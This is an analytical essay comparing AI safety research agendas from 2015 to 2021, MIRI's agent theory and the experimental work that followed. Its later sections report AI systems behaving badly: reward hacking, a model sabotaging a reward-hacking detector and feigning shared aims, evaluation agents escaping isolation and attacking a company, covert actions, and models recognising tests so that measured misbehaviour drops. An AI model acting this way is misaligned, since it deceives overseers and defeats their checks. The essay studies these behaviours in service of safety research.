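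Hendrycks and colleagues renamed side effects "unintended consequences" and kept the interest in agents that avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. They scored the problem 2 out of 3 for importance, 3 for neglect and 1 for tractability, compared with 3, 2 and 2 for proxy gaming. In their view, few people were working on side effects, and a large effort might not achieve much yet. Amodei and colleagues had proposed starting with a simple toy experiment involving vases. A method could work in that experiment and still leave the general problem unsolved, so the low tractability score doesn't mean the experiment failed.

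### The shrinking of the shutdown problem

In 2015, Russell and colleagues treated shutdown as a separate topic, defining the problem, explaining its cause and proposing research on it. They expected an agent with a task to resist being shut down or repurposed, or having its decision-making changed. They thought theoretical and practical work on corrigible systems looked "tractable and useful". They also linked avoiding shutdown to a second subgoal, acquiring resources, because information, security and freedom of action help with almost any task. They mentioned goals of limited scope and agents that heavily discount the future as possible remedies.

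Amodei and colleagues discuss shutdown only briefly, while covering side effects. They suggest that one way to avoid harming people's interests is to have the agent and a person work together towards the person's goals. They note that this could also stop an agent from blocking a person who wants to shut it down, and add in a parenthesis that shutdown is "an interesting problem in its own right". They refer readers to two papers from 2016, *The Off-Switch* by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, and *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. They don't cite *Corrigibility*, which Russell and colleagues had cited for the term.

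Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues give the problem one sentence, saying that unintended goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking sometimes emerge in systems and that researchers could try to detect and mitigate them. Soares and colleagues had tried to design a utility function that would give an agent no reason to resist correction, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would look for the unwanted goal in an already trained system.

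Hendrycks and colleagues admit that monitoring may not be enough. They cite an experiment in which simple digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being monitored, "played dead" until the monitoring ended, and then behaved differently. An agent that preserved itself in this way could pass an inspection. Because this discussion appears under monitoring, more of the document bears on self-preservation than its single sentence on the subject suggests.

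A likely reason the topic shrank is that Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could already study in modern systems, and Soares and colleagues had observed that programmers could switch off the systems of the time whenever they liked. Amodei and colleagues didn't argue that the topic was mistaken, and they called the problem interesting in a parenthesis.

At least two of the people who cared about shutdown in 2015 kept working on it. Russell, who had helped put it on the 2015 list, co-wrote the off-switch paper with three others, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2017 version of it. Armstrong, who helped write *Corrigibility*, also wrote about interruptible agents. Shutdown took up less space in the later agendas because other people were writing them.

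### The return of security and institutions

Amodei and colleagues moved security out of the main list and distinguished it from abuse in a footnote. Security covers attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face-recognition system, while abuse covers attacks that use a system, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into websites. They supported research on both.

The main text also kept some security work as a remedy. Russell and colleagues suggested "containers" for systems that might misbehave. Amodei and colleagues suggest a sandbox, a restricted environment to keep an agent away from its own reward signal, and cite a paper on containment by James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy. Kramar had helped to draft the 2015 priorities.

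Both kinds of attack returned in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues use another face-recognition system as an example, which controls the door to a building. An attacker has corrupted its training so that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They put this kind of hidden weakness, called a backdoor, under monitoring. They put inputs designed to fool a finished model under robustness, and automated hacking under systemic safety.

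The reasons for studying automated hacking had almost reversed. Russell and colleagues weren't sure whether AI would make security harder or easier in the long run, but they thought defenders seemed to have the advantage from a cryptographic point of view, and saw this as a possible reason to pursue defence wholeheartedly. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that attackers might gain the upper hand, because a model trained to hack could do work that then required specialised skills. They also recommended research on defence, and wanted it to be clearly defensive.

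Security probably returned to the list in 2021 partly because of Nicholas Carlini, who hadn't worked on either earlier document. The 2021 paper cites six papers he wrote or co-wrote, all about attacks on machine-learning systems or defences against them, and a researcher with that focus is likely to want security on the list. But new co-authors can't be the whole explanation, because Hendrycks and colleagues also point to systems that were rapidly learning to write code, and the 2016 paper predates those systems.

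Russell and colleagues wanted lawyers, economists and political scientists to study how governments should respond to AI. They mentioned the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission to give the American government the expertise it needed. Amodei and colleagues reduced all this to the question of how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning, and left it to others.

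Hendrycks and colleagues want machine-learning researchers to build tools for leaders. One tool would forecast political or industrial events over the following months or years. Another would suggest questions a leader had failed to ask and similar past cases. They want these tools because even a dependable technology can be dangerous in the wrong hands or at the wrong moment, as nuclear weapons were during the Cold War, when misunderstandings nearly led to catastrophe.

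Both documents cover military command. In 2015, Russell and colleagues asked how to fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that specific people remain responsible for them. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues asked how machine learning could help command centres make better forecasts. The topic thus changed from a legal question that could be studied without programming to a technical one that could be studied without law. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that policy and governance work is essential, but say they concentrated on machine learning experiments because they expected most of their readers to be technical.

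Law and economics also appeared on both lists, but their role changed. Like Russell and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that even very long laws need people to interpret them, and they suggested teaching models the law. Both groups also doubted that real GDP per head would be a good guide in a heavily automated economy. Russell and colleagues took this as a reason for economists to find better measures, while Hendrycks and colleagues worried about the goals that companies would give their systems.

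### What the authors wrote about earlier lists

When researchers described earlier agendas, they had an obvious chance to say that they had consciously abandoned agent theory for experiments, but they gave a different account.

Amodei and colleagues describe the 2015 priorities as covering several topics besides a "briefer" discussion of accidents. They discuss MIRI separately, as part of the futurist community. They saw the earlier document, then, as broad rather than theoretical, and their own as a longer treatment of one part of it.

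Amodei and colleagues say that informal writings by two of the six co-authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, inspired parts of the 2016 paper. Steinhardt had published an essay on the short-term and long-term challenges of AI safety in June 2015, and Christiano had been writing about AI control in a series of online posts. The paper's discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on one of Christiano's essays. For these two at least, the 2016 paper continued work they were already doing in the year that Russell and colleagues published their ideas.

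Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 2015 priorities as an early work that identified many possible avenues, "spanning robustness, machine ethics, research on AI's economic impact, and more". They don't name decision theory or self-modification, which were also among those priorities. They say MIRI's second agenda covers similar topics to the 2016 paper, which is true of some of its topics, but they don't mention MIRI's first agenda. Their summary therefore doesn't show that earlier lists included formal agent theory.

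Only the 2021 paper presents itself as a revision of an earlier list. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", written with five years of hindsight, and say they focus on problems that remain unsolved. Near the end of their appendix, they add that safety researchers have discarded some previously proposed problems, but they don't name them or give reasons. Safe exploration, for example, has no heading of its own in 2021, although they cite a benchmark for it when they discuss teaching agents to obey constraints. Its missing heading doesn't mean it had been solved, since the puzzles about correlated decisions had no agreed solution either when they were dropped from the list.

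### A map that held both kinds of work

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which appeared between the second and third agendas, covered agent theory and machine learning together. Richard Mallah, who had helped draft the 2015 priorities, wrote it as material for a conference. He borrowed heavily from both of MIRI's agendas, as well as from the 2016 paper and the 2015 priorities. Soares, Taylor and Christiano were among those who gave him comments.

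Mallah kept verification, security and control as chapters, renamed validity "validation", and added a chapter on foundations. The new chapter covers logical uncertainty, decision theory and the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for agents that trust their successors. Russell and colleagues had discussed the first two under validity and the third under verification, so grouping them made agent theory easier to find. The foundations chapter takes up only about four of roughly forty pages, though, while validation takes up about half.

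Mallah's list includes all five problems from 2016, some of them in odd places. Side effects appear under impact measures, a subtopic of limiting an agent's ambitions, which is itself a subtopic of averting the usual incentives to seek power or resist correction. Distributional shift comes under MIRI's problem of noticing when training data doesn't settle a case. Scalable oversight comes under control, alongside corrigibility. Mallah sorted the problems by what a safe agent should be like, while Amodei and colleagues had sorted them by where a design goes wrong, but a researcher could arrive at the same experiment from either scheme.

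This arrangement makes it harder to defend the common account that one agenda replaced another. Six months after the 2016 paper, the institute behind the 2015 open letter still listed Löb's theorem and had added reward capping and covariate shift. Mallah argued for a portfolio of research, on the grounds that many teams were working from very different assumptions. He also listed interpretability under "control", four years before Hendrycks and colleagues put similar work under "monitoring".

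More surprisingly, Mallah's map has no chapter on economics or law, the first two subjects in the document he had helped to draft. He did include ethics, misuse and the problem of combining different people's preferences. Perhaps he thought economists had their own maps, or perhaps the conference needed a technical one. Either way, the Future of Life Institute dropped the social questions and kept the agent theory, the reverse of what the common account suggests. Mallah had worked on both documents, so a change of authors can't explain the omission.

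### Counting the references

Headings are a matter of choice, and an author can give a subject a heading without knowing much about it. References are a rough check on what the authors had been reading. The counts below use the full reference lists and three rules:

- A work counts under MIRI if at least one of its authors had written for MIRI. For 2021, the lower figure counts only MIRI's own agenda.
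- A work counts under machine learning if it appeared at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, COLT and AISTATS) or in one of two journals (*Machine Learning* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Workshop papers, talks and preprints don't count.
- A work counts under law and economics if the authors cite it for a point about the economy, law, policy, weapons, privacy or fairness.

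| | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 85 | 170 | 210 |
| MIRI | 8 (9%) | 6 (4%) | 1 to 6 (0.5% to 3%) |
| Machine learning | 3 (4%) | 25 (15%) | 39 (19%) |
| Law and economics | 25 (29%) | 13 (8%) | 24 (11%) |

The 2021 count is a range because five works are borderline. Each has an author, Scott Garrabrant or Andrew Critch, whose research Amodei and colleagues had credited to MIRI. Garrabrant is an author of two. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the first, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others on the risks from learned optimization, on systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. They cite the second, David Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on variants of Goodhart's law, on proxy gaming. Critch is an author of the other three. If all five are counted, the number of MIRI references is the same in 2021 as in 2016,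 and only their share has fallen.

Applying the rule for law and economics also takes judgement. Amodei and colleagues cite seven works for methods from econometrics, the statistics of economic data, which they thought might help with distributional shift. These don't count because they aren't about AI's effect on the economy. One of them, a handbook chapter on networks and economic life, also looks like a mistaken citation. The 2021 figure includes three reports on the Boeing 737 MAX, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as an example of competition leading a company to neglect safety. Without these reports, the figure would be 21, or 10%.

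The share of references on machine learning rose, as the common account predicts, and the true rise is probably larger because both later documents cite dozens of preprints. More surprisingly, the share on law and economics dropped by 22 percentage points between 2015 and 2016, while the share for MIRI research dropped by about 6.

The common account has more support if we count all the work on agent theory, not just MIRI's. Russell and colleagues first cite 23 works, or 27% of their references, in their long-term passages on agent theory, which cover self-modification, the foundations of reasoning, and subgoals such as avoiding shutdown. Only six of these count as MIRI's. Most of the others are by computer scientists and mathematicians, including Russell himself. Another 12 works first appear in the short-term discussion of verification. Agent theory's share is therefore larger than verification's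 but about the same as that of law and economics, so "the formal theory of agents" is not a fair summary of the list.

The lists also include their authors' own work. Two of the three machine-learning references in 2015 are Russell's. In 2021, at least one of the four authors had worked on 12 of the 39. Hendrycks is an author of 13 of the 210 references, mostly on robustness and detecting unusual inputs. Some of the increase in machine-learning references therefore comes from machine-learning researchers citing their own papers, which is normal and is weak evidence that anyone else had changed direction.

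Agent theory left the main list between 2015 and 2016, but all the authors changed too, so there is almost no evidence that its removal reflects a change of mind. The evidence is better for the changes between 2016 and 2021, when the list grew broader, because two authors stayed. The main changes in that period were the return of security and institutions and the addition of interpretability.

Three documents with 11 authors between them can't show what the rest of the field was doing. That would require sorting each year's safety papers by subject, and even then the shares could mislead. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers on agent theory and 20 on trained systems in one year, then 20 and 180 five years later. Agent theory's share falls from half to a tenth, although as many people as before may be working on it. Finding out whether anyone had switched subjects would require following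 individual researchers.

A few people can be followed across the reference lists, and some of them took up new subjects. Christiano went from studying programs that cooperate using Löb's theorem to scalable oversight and then debate. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power, and later worked with Hendrycks and Steinhardt on teaching models human values. Garrabrant went from the coherence of logical beliefs to the risks of learned optimization. None of this shows that they thought the earlier work was a mistake. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, another of Critch's papers on the 2021 list, is mathematical theory about agents and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

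## Whether to start from theory or from experiments

In 2016, the year their own paper came out, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt also reviewed MIRI's work on formal agent theory as technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Their reviews and MIRI's replies are the most direct exchange between people who wanted to start from experiments and those who wanted to start from theory.

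Starting from experiments makes sense if lessons from present AI systems also hold for far more capable ones, and starting from theory makes sense if people can describe those systems before anyone has built them. Engineers who test a small model of a large structure also need to know whether their results will hold at a larger scale. A stone pillar that is twice as big in every direction weighs eight times as much, but its base has only four times the area, so each square centimetre carries twice the load. A pillar that stands in miniature may therefore crumble at full size. Engineers can correct for this because they know how weight and area grow, but nobody has a comparable rule for predicting whether a safety method that works on a weak AI system will work on a strong one.

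### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to assess, partly because it doesn't always fit within an academic subject. It asked MIRI to choose five noteworthy recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was still unpublished, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey had co-written the 2015 priorities and now worked for Open Philanthropy.

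The outside reviewers and the advisers had different questions to answer, according to an email reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). The reviewers had to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. The advisers had to judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risks from AI.

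Overall, both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That condition looks more likely now than in 2016, since the most capable systems are all deep neural networks.

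The four advisers who judged the agenda's relevance to AI risk had just published a rival agenda. The outside reviewers had not, but their role was not to judge relevance. But Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisers. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives more detailed reasons. One of the papers, *Inductive Coherence*, describes a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and keeps revising it. An outside reviewer objected that the running time is double-exponential in the number of revisions. If revision n took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish the fifth revision in about 4 seconds and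 the sixth in almost 600 years. Someone who had to act after the fifth revision would also have no way of knowing how far the program's probabilities were from their final values.

One of the advisers also argued that a program can miss some pattern and still be safe if its confidence is suitably low, whereas the paper's conditions allow a program to assign certainty to something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct this with more computing time.

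This adviser expected that studying a real system would easily produce stronger results, and gave an example of such research. Q-learning, a popular method in reinforcement learning, tends to overestimate how good a situation is because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is then 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, which averages 0.5. A later method, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. If the second set's errors are independent of the first's, the average is 0, the correct value. The adviser thought this kind of overconfidence was a more realistic danger than anything in MIRI's paper, and the remedy had already improved the performance of deep networks.

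*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the exception to the lukewarm verdict. HOL is a formal logic in which computers can check proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software for reasoning in HOL about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, to any depth the user chooses in advance. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried it on an actual program that updates itself.

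The two advisers who reviewed the HOL paper disagreed about its value for safety. One found it about as promising as other safety research. The other thought it less promising than usual, because future agents would probably rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped.

Soares had written down what he expected from the outside reviewers before they started.

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What happened |
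|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer found it uninteresting, and the other wasn't very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found problems in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, counting the advisers' |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The reviewer was impressed |

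He predicted the general mood correctly but was wrong about which paper would do best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the second paper's result incorrect. Soares later conceded that its proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications.

MIRI had warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are only weak evidence against its work. But a funder who accepts this has little besides MIRI's own opinion of itself to judge by. Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year but chose one of $500,000. It gave that much partly because few other people were doing this kind of research.

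### Where Soares and the advisers disagreed

Soares accepted some of the criticism. He thought practical advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic, and that good probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates. MIRI's research aimed to turn that hunch into a theory. He also agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

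He didn't accept that rules of thumb make the theory irrelevant, because a rule of thumb that approximates a failing method will probably fail too. The running time didn't bother him either. The existing ideal methods of prediction, such as Solomonoff's, can't run on any computer, so a method that takes an absurdly long time is an improvement.

Soares traced the dispute to two deeper disagreements with the advisers. He thought that making smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than they expected. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. He had in mind a shift as large as the one from expert systems, which follow rules written by people, to deep learning.

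If Soares was right about the second point, the theory didn't have to describe neural networks, because it could lead engineers to build a different kind of system that it did describe. This answers the objection that agent theory doesn't fit deep learning, but it requires the theory to change how engineers build AI, which is a demanding test. Ten years later, engineers still build the leading systems by training neural networks.

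### Dewey's 10%

Dewey spent roughly 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In 2017 he published his view of the part that aims at a complete, principled account of reasoning and decision-making. He agreed with MIRI that existing accounts were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave a mature version of this theory only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI, even if researchers did relatively little else. He lowered that to about 10% after taking other safety research into account.

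His main reason was that he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. Hutter's model of an ideal agent had existed since 2000, and the strongest evidence he could find of its value was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers considered it a useful source of inspiration. He also expected good basic science to attract more support from AI researchers than MIRI's work had. He didn't treat this as conclusive, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a real advance in philosophy.

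Soares replied that he meant the kind of theory that Shannon, Turing and Bayes produced. Bayes's rule helps engineers design learning systems and understand why they work. But it is a favourable example, because people remember the theories that turned out to be useful.

Soares illustrated why early understanding matters with a decision from the early 1970s about the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. A program that copies text until it reaches the mark can run past the memory set aside for the copy, and attackers still exploit this. Soares expected some equally small choices in the design of advanced AI to make it very hard to align with people's intentions. He expected most seriously flawed designs to simply not work, rather than cause a catastrophe.

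Dewey preferred training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied heavily on Christiano, who had argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know they wouldn't approve of it killing the user. A roughly correct system would then ask questions and accept correction, which would bring it closer to what people want.

Dewey also gave an argument for experiments that doesn't depend on how valuable the theory is. If a lack of understanding exposes people to many unforeseen failures, some of those failures will probably show up in weaker systems first. Researchers looking for them could then work out what theory they need. He admitted that this wouldn't catch every failure, because some might appear only in a system capable enough to hide its intentions until it could act on them.

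Even at 10%, Dewey favoured funding some of this theory, since hardly anyone else would. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues released the unpublished result in September 2016 as *Logical Induction*, and it became MIRI's best-received piece of theory. The paper treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are simple programs, and the prices count as reasonable if no trader that runs fairly fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

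Suppose the market prices every statement of the form "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share for each digit. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7, so the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps 40. The trader can keep doing this forever, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

Suppose the ten shares for a single digit, one for each value from 0 to 9, cost $1.20 together. A trader can sell all ten and will pay out only $1, because exactly one of the statements is true. It can do the same with the next digit, so the ten prices eventually have to add up to about $1.

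The first trader forces the prices to follow observed patterns, and the second forces them to be logically consistent. Soares explained that the two papers the reviewers disliked had each achieved one of these properties, and that the simple methods for achieving them were incompatible. He found neither paper especially compelling on its own. Logical induction achieves both properties but is far too slow to use.

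In 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), one of the main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction from an outstanding machine-learning researcher who was interested in safety. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now had a better case that the work might be extremely valuable. One expert's enthusiasm is modest evidence, but it does count against the idea that no outsider who understood machine learning could see value in the work.

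### MIRI's own verdicts

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) defended MIRI's theoretical work on different grounds. He wrote that solving these problems wouldn't directly show anyone how to build safe AI. The purpose was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old might be confused about how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity. Good mathematicians in 1700 were confused in the same way, but a student today can learn the concepts that clear it up.

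*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is the main statement of what remained confusing. Published as a series of posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, it deals with agents that have no clear boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, have to reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant mostly explain why these problems are hard rather than present results. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still counted this approach among the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

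In 2017, MIRI had also begun a second line of work that included experiments. Its staff built software to test their intuitions and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train neural networks. They wanted systems people could understand from the start. Soares said the work needed engineers as well as mathematicians, and that nobody involved expected it to end soon. MIRI kept most of the details private.

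Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Because the work was private, outsiders couldn't tell either. His judgement didn't cover MIRI's work on agent theory, such as logical induction and *Embedded Agency*, which was a separate programme and continued. In the same update, MIRI highlighted two new pieces of that work. Cartesian frames drop the assumption that the line between an agent and its environment is fixed, and infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent that hasn't considered the true explanation of what it sees.

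By 2024 MIRI no longer saw research as its main hope, and Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, ranked it below policy and communications. He wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other researchers were working on topics that missed the core difficulties. In a late 2023 poll answered by most MIRI researchers, the median estimate of the time until AI with general abilities was nine years. One dissenting colleague wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people to do experiments.

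MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed the change to growing pessimism about solving the technical problem in time and greater hope for agreements between governments. MIRI (2024) announced that its agent theory team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue independently. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the leadership had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

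MIRI thought that neither theory nor experiments were moving fast enough, and it never concluded that the experimenters had been right. In 2016 it had expected its theory to stay useful more or less regardless of when advanced AI arrived, but it no longer thought there was enough time to develop that theory.

### What the experiments produced

Amodei and colleagues had asked for agents that could learn from scarce feedback, and the first major result came within a year. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of an agent attempting a task, and to choose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment, and the agent trained on the predicted reward.

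If the network gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

For totals of 3 and 1, this is about 88%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training moves the two totals closer together and then reverses their order.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 human comparisons, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots that received the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for a backflip. Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent.

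The method also produced a new example of reward hacking. A robot that had to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to the person to be holding the object.

OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. A technique developed on games and simulated robots therefore carried over to much more capable systems, which is good evidence for starting with experiments. The technique's weakness carried over too, since the agent still learns what people approve of, and people can approve of something that only looks right.

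*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced eight small test environments, several of them for problems on the 2016 list. The agent moves around a grid and sees its reward, while a hidden second score records whether it behaved as the designers intended. In the test for side effects, for example, the shortest path makes the agent push a box into a corner, and the box can't be moved out again. Two standard deep-learning agents couldn't solve the environments satisfactorily.

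Two of the eight tests cover subjects that Amodei and colleagues had left off their main list. One measures whether an agent avoids being interrupted. In the other, the agent can drink whisky, which earns it points but makes most of its later moves random, so it has to consider how changing itself will affect its later behavior. These are very simple versions of the shutdown and self-modification problems, and they don't address the difficulty with proofs. But they show that an experimenter could start work on both problems without waiting for the theory, although a remedy that works on a tiny grid may tell us little about a system that can use the internet.

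Side effects and safe exploration seem to have received the least later attention of the five problems, judging by how Hendrycks and colleagues treated them in 2021. This is probably because researchers turned to language models, which can't do physical damage while they learn to write. That reason is weaker now that companies train and test language models as agents that act on real computers.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

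Reward hacking has the most evidence that early findings carried over. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program early with a signal that makes the testing software record a pass. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models and that they knew were vulnerable.

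The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

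One remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer connected cheating with being the kind of system that does harm. Nobody derived this result from a theory of agents, and it would have been hard to discover without training a model. But the study was partly artificial, since the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose the environments.

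A less artificial case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, investigated and reported its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

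The agents that Amodei and colleagues knew of in 2016 exploited glitches in video games, while agents in 2026 attacked a real company, apparently because of how they would be scored. So it was reasonable to expect the small problem to grow into a large one. It is less clear that remedies for the small problem also work on the large one. The 2026 agents got past the isolation meant to contain them, and the 2016 paper suggests isolation as a way to keep an agent away from its reward signal.

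### Models that recognise tests

Experiments have another weakness if a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to read and apply rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information. Across a wide range of tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% of the time afterwards.

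Some of this otherwise impressive improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. Their written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this affected the results. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't.

Experiments could mislead if models can tell when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If its successor recognises 99% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, although the two models are equally dangerous in use.

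This finding supports Soares and Fallenstein's distrust of tests more than it supports their proposed solution. Engineers can't use any result in agent theory to find out whether o3 would behave the same way in real use. Researchers discovered the problem by running experiments and reading the models' reasoning, as Dewey had hoped they would with early failures. This method may stop working if models learn to recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

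### What would change each side's mind

Dewey said his estimate would be most likely to rise if someone applied a complete formal account of reasoning to an existing AI system and learned something useful from it. His main objection would be gone if, for example, logical induction predicted a specific error in how a language model judges mathematical claims, and engineers then found the error and used the theory to fix it. In the Open Philanthropy reviews, one of the advisers said the theory could also matter if future AI turned out to be radically different from deep reinforcement learning, or if progress was so fast that any preparation was valuable.

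Soares's position depends on how hard it is to make AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, so he should be less confident if remedies developed on weak models keep working on much stronger ones. To check whether they do, researchers could develop a remedy on one model and apply it unchanged to its successors. They would need to compare its effect in tests and in records of real use, because a model might recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose misbehaviour stays at 1% in tests of three successive models. If it also stays at 1% in real use, the remedy still works on the later models. If it rises in real use from 1% to 3% and then to 8%, the remedy is failing as the models improve, and the tests aren't detecting the failure.

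## Whether safety needs proofs, benchmarks or layers of protection

Before releasing a model, a developer must decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Each of the three agendas implies a standard without stating one. Russell and colleagues wanted guarantees. Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that keep working outside the experiment that produced them. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted benchmarks, which are standard tests that score each system, and several layers of protection, since any one might fail.

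### What tools can prove about neural networks

A proof covers every case in a range, including the ones an attacker would choose. A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a figure with 1,466 digits. Nobody can test them all, but a proof can show that a network gives every one of them the same label. The proof's result also doesn't depend on whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

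Most verification tools follow ranges of numbers through the network. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the output is the first copy minus the second, plus 0.6. The output is always 0.6. But a tool that tracks each unit separately records only that both copies are between 0 and 1, so it calculates an output between −0.4 and 1.6 and can't prove that the output is positive. If it splits the range of x in half and analyzes each half separately, its ranges allow the copies to differ by at most 0.5, so the calculated output is at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

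Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since halving the range of each of 30 inputs produces about a billion cases. The best tools therefore also track how the units depend on the input, and split only when necessary.

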